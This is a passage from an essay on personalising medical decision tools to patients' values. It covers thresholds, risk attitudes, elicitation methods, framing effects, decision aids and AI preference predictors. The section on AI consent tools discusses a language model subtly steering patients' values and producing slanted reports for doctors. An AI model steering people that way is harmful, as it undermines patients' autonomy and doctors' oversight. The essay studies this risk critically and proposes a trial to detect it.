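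They add that a single probability may look more precise than it is, especially if the training data were limited or unrepresentative, and that giving a range might be more honest. A range can still be enough for a recommendation. If a scan's probability of cancer is between 4 and 12%, Ruth should still stay at home and Sara should come back. Only Mei, whose threshold of 10% falls inside the range, has a difficult decision. Clinicians might also be unwilling to use the profiles or unprepared for them, since following a fixed threshold is less work.

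### When patients weigh risk differently

The threshold formula assumes that people should maximise expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, argues that this is only one rational way to deal with risk. She discusses volunteers for early trials of HIV cures, some of whom accept large risks for a small chance of benefit. They might do this because they care about advancing science or overestimate their chances. But they might also understand the odds and give the best outcome more weight than its probability.

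Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a risk function to the utilities and probabilities. This function converts the chance of the better outcomes into the weight they get in the decision. A cautious person might give a 50% chance of a better outcome a weight of only 0.4, leaving 0.6 for the worse one. A bolder person might give the better outcome 0.6.

Suppose Mei is cautious in this way and squares the probability of the better outcomes, which is a simple function of the right shape. Her scan gives her a 0.94 chance of not having cancer. Squaring that gives a weight of 0.884, which leaves 0.116 for having cancer. The benefit of a biopsy is now 0.116 × 9 = 1.05 and the harm is 0.884, so she should have the biopsy. Her threshold for having one has dropped from a 10% chance of cancer to about 5%, even though she still thinks missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a needless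 biopsy.

A system that recorded only her utilities would therefore give her the wrong advice. A designer could produce the same threshold by setting her *B* to about 18.5, but this would misstate how she feels about cancer and give wrong advice in decisions with different probabilities. The system needs a separate measure of her attitude to risk. Buchak notes that people's attitudes to risk differ between domains, so Mei's answers to a bank's questionnaire would be a poor guide to her attitude to medical risks.

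In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) argues that doctors should defer to patients' attitudes to risk for the same reasons that they defer to patients' values. Doing so respects the patient's autonomy, and her preferences are usually a good guide to what is good for her. He considers the objection that an attitude to risk may be just a habit of deciding, like making lists or going with gut instinct, which nobody expects a doctor to copy. He also imagines a patient who always plays it safe and wishes she didn't. He answers both problems by saying that doctors should follow only the attitudes that patients endorse when they think about them. This seems right in principle, but it is hard to learn which attitudes a patient endorses from a form she fills in before a mammogram.

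### Ranking two treatments

Thresholds work for decisions about whether to act. When the choice is between treatments, the patient's values can be used to rank them instead. Suppose patients live 24 months on average with one cancer drug but are left with lasting nerve damage, while a gentler drug gives them 15 months with few side effects. A patient assigns a utility of 0.9 to life on the gentler drug and *q* to life with nerve damage.

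Multiplying months by utility, as NICE does with years, gives 24*q* for the stronger drug and 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 for the gentler one. The two are equal when *q* = 0.5625. A retired teacher who rates life with nerve damage at 0.8 gets 19.2 quality-adjusted months from the stronger drug, so it ranks first for him. The pianist might put *q* at 0.4, which gives 9.6 months, so the gentler drug ranks first for her.

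The ranking can look more certain than it is. For a patient who puts *q* at 0.55, the gentler drug scores 13.5 and the stronger drug 13.2, a difference of about nine days. At 0.58, the stronger drug would rank first. Few people can tell 0.55 from 0.58, so a system that shows her only the top-ranked drug hides a near tie. It would be more useful to tell her that the ranking changes at about 0.56, close to her own answer.

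Multiplying months by utility also assumes that every month counts the same. A man whose daughter is getting married in a year and a half may want the stronger drug even if he rates life with nerve damage at 0.5, because on the other drug he probably won't live to see the wedding. No value of *q* expresses this properly. A doctor could learn about the wedding in a minute of conversation, which is a good reason to let doctors change the ranking.

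### Scoring several criteria at once

Patients often care about more than two things. Multi-criteria scoring, or multi-criteria decision analysis, gives each option a score on every criterion, multiplies each score by the patient's weight for that criterion, and adds up the results. The numbers here are invented, and the scores are out of 100.

| Criterion | Patient's weight | Stronger drug | Gentler drug |
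|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 50% | 100 | 60 |
| Use of the hands | 30% | 20 | 90 |
| Few hospital visits | 20% | 40 | 70 |
| **Total** | | **64** | **71** |

The gentler drug has the higher total, and both doctor and patient can see why. But the result depends on how the designer set up the scales. The gentler drug scores 60 for survival if 0 means no extra survival. If the designer instead sets 0 at the shortest survival among the options, the gentler drug scores 0, its total falls to 41, and the stronger drug is recommended, even though the patient's weights have not changed.

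The question "How important is survival?" has no clear answer until the patient knows how much survival is at stake. It is better to ask how much going from 15 months of survival to 24 matters to her compared with keeping the feeling in her fingers. Designers also need to avoid overlapping criteria, because a system that lists numb fingers and trouble with buttons as separate items counts the same nerve damage twice.

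Adding up scores also lets a very good result on one criterion make up for a terrible one on another, which some patients would not accept. If the pianist would refuse any drug likely to end her playing, the system should remove those drugs from her list before scoring the rest.

### Treatment rules that use preferences

All these examples depend on knowing what each drug will do for the patient. Statisticians estimate this from trial data and use the estimates to build treatment rules, which recommend a treatment based on a patient's details. Most rules are designed to get the best average result on a single outcome. *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (Butler, Laber and colleagues, 2018) adds the patient's preferences as an input.

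Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, a set of lecture slides, explain the method. It scores a treatment's results as

*U* = *wy* + (1 − *w*)*z*

where *y* is symptom relief, *z* is freedom from side effects, and *w* is the weight that the patient gives to symptom relief. The rule first uses trial data to predict *y* and *z* for this patient on each drug. It then estimates *w* from her answers to a questionnaire, and recommends the drug with the higher *U*. Kosorok and colleagues think it would be convenient if patients could choose *w* themselves, but that this isn't feasible without special training.

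Butler and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, a trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They compared perphenazine, an older drug, with four newer ones treated as a single group. At the start of the trial, patients had answered ten yes-or-no questions about their attitudes to medication, and the analysis used nine of them. Rules based only on symptoms tended to recommend the newer drugs, while rules based only on side effects tended to recommend perphenazine. With patients' preferences included, the recommendations fell somewhere in between.

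Kosorok and colleagues also present a proof that, with enough patients and questions, the rule does as well as one based on everyone's true preferences, provided the model correctly describes how answers relate to preferences. Yes-or-no answers can rank patients by how much they mind side effects. To turn that ranking into values of *w*, the statistician has to assume how preferences are spread across the population, and a different assumption would give the same patient a different weight. The CATIE analysis shows what the rule would recommend, but not whether patients would have been happier with it.

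Preferences can also change during a long illness. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, describe a student with epilepsy who lives in a city. He might accept a higher risk of seizures, and give up driving, to keep a clear head for his studies. After moving to the suburbs, he might change his mind. In their method, which can handle more than two drugs, patients report their preferences again at each stage of treatment. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) adds patients' reports of their satisfaction after treatment, which may be more informative because by then they have experienced the trade-off. The evidence for both methods so far comes from simulated patients.

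Another way to get the weights is to infer them from what doctors have prescribed. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* treats clinicians' decisions as a rough guide to what their patients wanted. In one simulation by Kosorok and colleagues, doctors chose the best treatment for only 60% of 100 patients, and the average utility was 0.39. A rule learned from those decisions reached 1.75, close to the maximum of 1.90. However, the simulated doctors were all trying to do what was best by their patients' values. Real doctors' choices also reflect their own values and mistaken beliefs, which would be built into the inferred weights as if they were the patient's values.

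### Showing which values favour which treatment

In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) work out the range of preferences for which each treatment is best, instead of asking for exact weights. They call this inverse preference elicitation. One of their examples has four treatments and two outcomes, and the ranges in the last column follow from their numbers.

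| Treatment | Value if only the first outcome matters | Value if only the second matters | Best when the weight on the second is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Above 75% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Never |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 43 to 75% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Below 43% |

A patient looking at this table doesn't need to know whether her preference weight is 55% or 60%, because treatment 3 is best either way. Nobody needs to consider treatment 2. If her preference weight is around 43%, treatments 3 and 4 are about equally good, and she can choose by cost or by how often she has to take the drug. Lizotte and colleagues built an example for schizophrenia that covers symptoms, weight gain and quality of life.

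This is probably the best of these methods for a consultation, at least when there are only two or three outcomes. The patient can see how far her values would have to shift before the advice changed, and an error in measuring them matters only if they are close to that point. With six or seven outcomes, the ranges would be very hard to draw or explain.

### Comparing models across thresholds

A hospital has to choose its software before it knows what its future patients want. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, helps with this by comparing models across a range of thresholds. At each threshold *t*, it calculates

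net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where *n* is the number of patients. The last fraction is the ratio of *H* to *B*. At a threshold of 10% it equals 1/9, so nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical study of men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has an aggressive cancer. A further test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. The formula gives these net benefits, in cancers found per 100 men, at the thresholds Sara, Mei and Ruth had for breast screening. The net benefit of giving nobody a biopsy is always 0.

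| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy men who test positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | −12.5 | 1.8 |

A man who is as worried about cancer as Sara is should skip the test and have the biopsy, because the test misses more cancers than he would accept. Men with the other two thresholds are better off with the test. The study also includes a prediction model, which does better than either strategy except at thresholds below 2 or 3%. At 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers.

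If one model has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, the hospital can buy it without deciding whose values are right, and each patient can still have a personal threshold. Yu and colleagues mention decision curves, which plot net benefit against the threshold, as a way to evaluate models without measuring anyone's utilities. If the curves cross within the reasonable range, the best model depends on the patient's threshold.

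Someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable. Vickers and colleagues think no patient or doctor should demand a risk above 20% before agreeing to a prostate biopsy. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection*, which evaluates a blood test for use alongside mammograms, covers thresholds from 1 to 30%. Nobody has checked the software for patients whose thresholds fall outside the chosen range. Vickers and colleagues also stress that decision curves are a research tool, not for direct use in the clinic.

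### Tuning a language model

A language model has no threshold or *w* to adjust, so tuning it to a patient means changing either its input or its training. The simplest method is to describe the patient's values in the prompt. For example, a doctor can write that the patient is a pianist who would give up several months of life to keep the feeling in her hands. This requires no retraining and is easy to change at the next appointment. But the prompt doesn't specify how much "several months" should count against a given risk of nerve damage, and nobody can see how the model weighs them. Stating the weight as a number in the prompt removes some of the vagueness.

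Another option is to put worked examples in the prompt, as Kohane did in his triage experiment. Few patients have made enough serious medical decisions to supply such examples, though they could say what they would choose in hypothetical cases. A patient's choices also reflect her beliefs as well as her values, just as a doctor's do.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, using the same kinds of training that gave it its default values. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from answers that people have written. A second method needs only people's rankings of the model's answers. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and training then adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These methods can have a large effect. Yu and colleagues note that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version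 of InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning suits a hospital or a profession better than an individual, because a sick person can't rank thousands of answers and would have to start again if she changed her mind. A single reward model could instead be trained to take the patient's weights as an input, much as Butler and colleagues' rule takes *w*, and so score answers differently for the pianist and the retired teacher. Yu and colleagues think it is difficult to write a reward function for medicine because clinical situations and patients' utilities vary so much.

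Each of these methods relies on the language model to apply the values it is given, which models do with mixed success. Designers could instead have the model only talk to the patient, suggest a value for *q* or for the ratio of *B* to *H*, and pass that number to an ordinary formula. If the model misunderstood the pianist and put *q* at 0.7, she or her doctor could see the number on the screen and correct it before the system ranked the drugs.

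## Can a patient's values be measured by asking?

The pianist's choice of cancer drug depended on one number, the 0.4 she gave to life with nerve damage. Real patients don't have such numbers ready, so somebody has to ask for them. Researchers were doing this with individual patients by the 1970s. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer. Surgery might give them a better chance of living five years than radiation would, but it carried an immediate risk of death. The patients were quite averse to that risk, and when the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival data, radiation was the better plan for several of them. A system that ranked treatments by five-year survival would have recommended surgery to them all.

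*The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982) called this an important demonstration but recommended more research in real clinics before doctors relied on such methods. The main worry since then has been that people's answers depend on how and when they are asked.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is a rating scale. The pianist marks a point on a line from 0, for death, to 100, for full health. If she puts life with nerve damage at 40, her utility for that life is 0.4. This takes seconds, but she doesn't have to give anything up, so it is hard to know how well the number reflects her values.

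The standard gamble makes her take a risk. She imagines choosing between living with nerve damage for certain and a treatment that will either restore her to full health or kill her at once. The interviewer changes the chance of death until she can't decide between the two. Suppose this happens when the treatment has an 85% chance of working and a 15% chance of killing her. With full health at 1 and death at 0, her utility for life with nerve damage is

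*u* = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

In the time trade-off, which the EQ-5D interviewers used, she instead says how many years of life she would give up. Suppose her answer gives a utility of 0.7.

One person can easily give all three answers. The answers here are invented, but rating scales do tend to produce the lowest utilities and gambles the highest. The table uses each answer to compare her two drugs, keeping the gentler drug's score at 13.5 quality-adjusted months.

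| Method | Her utility for life with nerve damage | Stronger drug, in quality-adjusted months | Drug ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.40 | 9.6 | Gentler |
| Time trade-off | 0.70 | 16.8 | Stronger |
| Standard gamble | 0.85 | 20.4 | Stronger |

A designer who chooses the rating scale is therefore also choosing the pianist's drug. Part of the difference between the methods' results comes from her attitudes to risk and time, which the methods measure along with her feelings about numb hands. A cautious person will refuse a gamble with death even if she finds her condition hard to bear. If the pianist squares the probability of the better outcome, as Mei did when deciding about her biopsy, her answer to the gamble implies a utility of 0.85², or about 0.72, which is very close to her time trade-off result. The time trade-off is also distorted, because someone who cares little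 about the distant future will readily give up years and seem to mind the condition more than she does.

In a discrete choice experiment, a person chooses between treatments instead of giving a number. Each question presents two imaginary treatments that differ in several ways, such as survival, numbness and hospital visits. A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain the choices. Suppose each extra month of survival adds 0.2 to a treatment's appeal and lasting numbness subtracts 1.2. Six extra months of survival would then be needed to make up for the numbness. The questions resemble real decisions, but one patient rarely answers enough of them for a precise estimate, so researchers mostly use the method to study groups. *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* reviews attempts to use it with individuals, in online tools that can calculate a personal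 result immediately.

### Lung cancer in two wordings

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil et al., 1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reproduces the figures from a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation. One version described the outcomes as survival. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The other version gave the same facts as deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23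 and 78 for radiation. Only 18% chose radiation when they read about survival, but 44% did when they read about deaths. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the wording than patients.

This is a problem for the claim that a tuned system respects autonomy. The system would present its advice as reflecting the patient's own values, even though the advice depended partly on whether a designer had worded the questions with "alive" or "dead". She would also find the advice harder to object to than Watson's colour-coded recommendations, because she gave the answers herself.

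However, much of the effect may have been a reading error. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, point out that the death figures are running totals, so the 32 people who have died by one year include the 10 who died during treatment. A reader who adds the three figures for each treatment gets 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients and 101 among 100 radiation patients, and may conclude that radiation is safer in the long run. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with the survival figures, because 90, 68 and 34 clearly describe one shrinking group.

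Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with Italian students, first with running totals and then with separate counts for each period, such as "10 will die during treatment, 22 more" by one year.

| Experiment | Chose surgery, survival wording | Chose surgery, death wording |
|---|---|---|
| McNeil and colleagues, running totals | 82% | 56% |
| Macchi and Zulato, first study, running totals | 81% | 20% |
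| Macchi and Zulato, second study, running totals | 64% | 22% |
| Macchi and Zulato, second study, separate counts | 73% | 71% |

The effect of the wording disappeared when people read separate counts of deaths instead of running totals. In a third study, of 430 people, about half of those who read running totals complained that the numbers were wrong. Macchi and Zulato say misreading is only one possible interpretation, and they cite an earlier experiment by Almashat and colleagues that found a framing effect even with separate counts. But if misreading is the right explanation, most people had a fairly steady preference for long-term survival, and a badly written question hid it.

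That would be much less damaging to value tuning. In Pugh's terms, the problem would lie in people's beliefs about their options, and a designer can fix that by using separate counts and checking that the patient understands them. The system could also ask the question in both wordings and point out any contradiction. A patient who sees that she chose surgery in one version and radiation in the other can work out which answer she stands by.

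### When the question creates the preference

Better arithmetic won't remove every inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman use the term "invariance" for the principle that two descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They asked 150 people to make two decisions about money at the same time. In the first, most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750.

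Each choice seems reasonable, and 73% of people made both. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When people saw the combined options, they always chose the better one.

Psychologists describe preferences like these as constructed. People work out a value while answering rather than recalling one they already hold, and whatever the question makes prominent affects the result. This is especially likely with medical questions because the choices are so unfamiliar. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 executives, to weigh survival against keeping their voices if they had cancer of the larynx. About 20% would have chosen radiation, which preserves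 speech but offers a lower chance of survival than surgery. Few of the volunteers can have had a settled view before the interview.

If a patient forms a value only when asked about it, a system can't be tuned to match a value that was already there. But people can make autonomous choices without having ready-made values. On Pugh's account, autonomy depends on how a person reaches a choice, and people often discover what they care about by thinking through a hard case. The threat to autonomy comes from answers that depend on something the patient would consider irrelevant, such as which side effect the form listed first.

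The money experiment suggests a partial remedy. A patient who is asked about survival, numbness and hospital visits on separate screens may give three sensible answers that together lead the system to recommend a drug she doesn't want. The system should show her the recommendation that results from her answers and let her change them.

### Before and after illness

People with a chronic illness or disability often rate their lives higher than healthy people think they would rate their own in the same condition. They learn new ways to do things, find other things to enjoy, and stop comparing each day with their life before. Healthy people tend to imagine what they would lose and overlook what else their lives would contain.

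Most patients who face a treatment decision have never experienced at least one of the possible outcomes. The pianist has never had numb hands. Suppose she rates life with nerve damage at 0.4 now but would rate it at 0.6 after living with it for a year. At 0.6, the stronger drug would rank first, with 14.4 quality-adjusted months. A system that uses her present values would still recommend the gentler drug, even though she might later have been content with the stronger one.

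This doesn't mean the system should use the higher number. She may reach 0.6 partly by giving up on music, and she can reasonably count that as a loss even if her future self would not. People with the condition can also lower their expectations without getting any better. How others have adapted is still useful evidence, and she should see it with the survival figures before she answers. If she still says 0.4, the system should use it. Replacing her answer with other patients' ratings would be paternalistic, even if those patients know more about numb hands than she does.

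Values also change during an illness, for good reasons and bad. Studies that repeat questions about end-of-life treatment generally find that most people give the same answer again, but a sizeable minority don't. Some of the changed answers are noise, as with the people who changed their minds about the same pair of kidney patients. Others reflect events such as a bad month on chemotherapy or the birth of a grandchild. A tuned system needs to record when the patient gave each answer, so that it can take these changes into account, and ask again before any important decision.

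### Are stated values good enough to use?

A measurement of a patient's values only has to be accurate enough for the decision. The pianist's recommendation changes when her utility for life with nerve damage is about 0.56. If her answers on different days and by different methods range from 0.3 to 0.5, they all lead to the gentler drug, even though they are very inconsistent. If they range from 0.4 to 0.85, as in the table of methods, the choice should not be left to a formula, and she and her doctor need to talk about why her answers differ.

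Leaving her values out of the system doesn't avoid these problems. Someone else then has to judge how bad nerve damage would be for her, and physicians in the lung cancer experiment were as sensitive to wording as the other participants. A doctor who guesses also hasn't lived with numb hands, and knows less about her life than she does.

The best evidence that asking helps comes from patient decision aids. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, including heart drugs and joint replacement. The trials compared aids with usual care, which could include general information. In the 21 trials that measured whether people made an informed choice that matched their values, those who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to do so. If 40 in 100 patients would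 make such a choice without an aid, about 70 would with one (plausible range 58 to 85).

The reviewers rate this evidence as moderately certain. They are more confident that aids improve knowledge, by about 12 points out of 100, and make people clearer about their own values. Aids also reduced the proportion of people who left the decision to the clinician by about 28%, but made no difference to regret.

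These results weaken, but don't refute, the case that stated values are too unreliable to use. If the wording of an aid influenced both a patient's stated values and her choice, value congruence would be high even if neither matched what she would want on reflection. Some of the gain may also come from better knowledge, since the measure counts informed choices. And the trials tested help with thinking, not software that turns patients' answers into a ranking.

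Individual aids also vary in how well they work. In *Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making*, a small trial in thyroid cancer, patients with the aid scored no better on knowledge, informed choice or control over the decision than those with usual care. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested an exercise closely related to the discrete choice experiment. Its software picks each question based on earlier answers. People who did the exercise made choices that matched their values better, but they felt no clearer about those values and no less conflicted, so asking them whether it helped would have missed this benefit.

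### Can AI help people work out what they want?

A language model can ask a patient what she meant by an answer, whereas a questionnaire can't detect that she misunderstood a question. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that models could help patients "give precision" to their values. Someone who says she wants to stay independent might mean living without a carer, driving, or being able to play the piano, and each could favour a different treatment.

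One proposed consent process has four steps. The patient first discusses her goals with a doctor. She then talks to a consent application at home, for as long as she likes, about the options and what matters to her. The application writes a report for the doctor on her questions, her concerns and any signs that she has misunderstood something. Finally, the doctor reads the report, talks to her about whatever remains unclear, and confirms her consent. Patients who are embarrassed to take up a doctor's time with small questions might ask the application instead.

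Allen and colleagues also warn that a model could subtly steer patients as they form the values it is supposed to clarify. This risk follows from the research on constructed preferences. Suppose the pianist says she is frightened of missing her daughter's graduation, and the model replies, "So living longer is your main priority?" She hadn't thought of it that way, but it sounds right, and she agrees. Her oncologist then reads in the report that she puts survival first. Nobody has lied to her or overruled her, and the transcript shows her agreeing.

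A fixed questionnaire can steer people too, but a critic can read it and test other wordings. This is harder with a model, which phrases things differently in every conversation. *Accountability for large language models in health care* argues that a model's confident tone and the order in which it presents information can amplify framing effects, and that patients should know AI is shaping what they read. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, mention a further concern that personalised systems could become echo chambers, reinforcing what a patient already believes.

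The doctor who reads the report may not catch its errors. Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing errors, and between 35 and 45% of the physicians sent them unedited. A slanted summary of a patient's values would be harder to spot than a factual mistake, unless the doctor asks the patient about it directly.

Few studies have tested whether these tools help. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on how AI affects decisions that patients and clinicians make together, and found 30 conceptual papers and only six experimental studies. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate review of 67 studies on AI and patients' values. Most of the tools in those studies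 predicted what patients would want, few helped patients think about their own priorities, and most were still theoretical or at the proof-of-concept stage. The paper concludes that AI may suggest priorities or prompt questions, but must not replace the patient's own current account when she can give one.

Clinicians seem to want this kind of help. For *Healthcare Professionals’ perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health*, Auf, Nygren and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Sweden, who thought AI could help clarify patients' values and fit care to them. One nurse worried that a text-only system would miss suicidal thoughts and other things that patients only hint at.

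A trial could fairly easily measure whether models steer patients' values. Researchers could randomly assign patients to discuss the same decision with a model instructed to lean towards either longer life or comfort. If the two groups came away with different values, and kept them after reading each other's arguments, the models would have done more than clarify values the patients already held.

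### Time, wording and a heart-pump calculator

Asking takes time that clinics may not have. In the Cochrane review, consultations were 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used a decision aid during them, but not when patients used one beforehand. These averages come from trials, where someone makes sure the aid is used. *Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making* notes that aids for parents of newborns often go unused, or are given to them without explanation or protected time for questions.

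*A multi-site study of clinician perspectives*, by Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby, followed one tool for five years, from its design into routine care. The tool is for people with advanced heart failure who are considering a left ventricular assist device, a pump implanted to help the heart. It estimates their chance of surviving one and two years, with and without the pump. The researchers conducted 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators at six US centres.

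Early versions showed the chance of dying, but the cardiologists asked for the chance of surviving, with the figure without the pump first so that patients could see the improvement. Many felt that other doctors had made patients too negative about the pump. Some wanted to colour high risk red, while others thought red would bias people. Dexter and colleagues think a slightly positive lean may be justifiable when patients arrive with an overly negative view. But describing outcomes in terms of survival also made surgery more popular in the lung cancer experiment, so a patient's stated preference for the pump could partly reflect what her cardiologists wanted her to notice.

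The cardiologists also worried about time. One asked whether he was supposed to sleep two hours a day or do risk models. Most had first wanted to give patients the results themselves, but over time they handed the job to nurse coordinators. The coordinators generally found it a small addition to the teaching sessions they already ran, and one estimated that it took two or three minutes. The sites had an advantage because they were already using a decision aid from the same research group. Even so, one coordinator felt that giving patients personal survival figures was outside her role and declined, which stopped the tool's introduction at her site.

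The study probably gives a favourable picture of the workload. Two of its three authors belong to the group that built the system, the cardiologists had agreed to champion it, and the analysis doesn't include patients' views. The calculator also supplies only probabilities, so the extra two or three minutes covered showing a patient her chances but not finding out how she would weigh a longer life against the complications of living with a pump.

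## What if the patient cannot say what they want?

Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important decision when one comes up. Some have had a stroke or a serious accident, and others are delirious. Somebody else has to decide for them, and software might help by predicting what the patient would have chosen.

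Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) begin *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Doctors revive her, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, a document that records what treatment someone would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

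### Substituted judgement and best interests

In many countries, the people who decide for S, her surrogates, should use substituted judgement, which means choosing what she would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this into a factual claim about what S would have decided in her present situation and a moral claim that her surrogates ought to decide the same. When a patient has never been able to decide, as with babies, or nobody can work out the patient's wishes, surrogates instead use the best-interests standard and choose whatever would be best for the patient overall.

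Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of priority. Wishes the patient expressed in advance come first, followed by wishes that surrogates can infer from her values and past choices. Her best interests come last, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in her position. The order runs from personal values to shared ones. If S's family can't work out what she wanted, they will use a reasonable person's values in place of hers.

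Surrogates often mispredict what the patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives, citing a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. Earp and colleagues add that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, which is when the patient's values matter most. Many surrogates also feel guilt and doubt about their decisions.

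### Predicting from similar people

In 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* proposed software called a "population-based treatment indicator". A clinician would enter the patient's characteristics and circumstances, and the software would report what similar people wanted in similar situations. It might show, for example, that 90% of them would want a breathing tube.

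Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea in 2014 as the patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what they would choose in hypothetical medical situations, record details such as their age, sex, education and religion, and find which details go with which choices. The results might show that most young women with a background like S's would refuse tube feeding in her condition.

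Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use such a prediction. It could be an aid to discussion between clinicians and surrogates, a weak default that applies unless a surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it goes against the patient's values.

Many people support the use of patient preference predictors. In a survey of 1,169 people by Wendler and colleagues, 78.9% said they would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% said they would not (cited in Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*). For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had been surrogates, and 21 supported the idea. But they thought surrogates should control how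 predictors were used, and there was concern that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care. The other five saw no use for a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

### May other people's answers stand in for hers?

Personal and shared values are hardest to distinguish here. The predictor is meant to find S's own values, but apart from a few facts about her, all its evidence comes from other people.

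Critics such as John and Sharadin argue that reaching the right answer is not enough to respect S's autonomy. Her reason for refusing tube feeding would never have been that most women of her age and education refuse it. On the strictest version of this view, surrogates may use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have used herself. Mainz adds that people can care about how others work out their wishes, and some would hate to have theirs inferred from their demographic group.

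The strictest version requires too much. Suppose S's husband remembers her saying she would never want to live like this, but doesn't know why she felt that way. He can still report her preference, and few people would think he was failing to respect her. Earp and colleagues use a similar example to defend their predictor. The example supports Rid and Wendler's predictor less, because the husband's evidence came from S herself.

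A more serious problem is who bears the errors. Imagine 100 women in S's condition, of whom 80 would refuse tube feeding and 20 would want it. Suppose families guess correctly 68% of the time, whatever the woman would want, and the predictor predicts refusal for all 100.

| Who decides | Correct for the 80 who would refuse | Correct for the 20 who would want it | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
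| Families | 54 | 14 | 68 |
| Predictor | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The predictor gives 12 more women what they would have chosen, but it is wrong for everyone in the minority. As with the kidney equation, changing the method moves the errors from one group to another. A real predictor would use enough detail to divide the women into smaller groups, but it would still be wrong for a woman who was unusual for her group.

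This is a good reason not to make the prediction a strong default. The prediction does less harm as an aid to discussion, because a husband who knows that S disagreed with most of her friends about such things can say so. If nobody knows anything about her wishes, group data seem acceptable, since the alternative, the best-interests standard, is no more personal. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that even if impersonal data had no place in substituted judgement, predictors could still make best-interests decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. They note that such decisions are common in intensive care.

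### A language model of one patient

In 2024, Earp and colleagues responded to the autonomy objection by proposing a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. They would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as medical records, emails, blog posts, and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Developers could repeat the more relevant sources in training to give them more weight. Doctors and family could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what S would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved.

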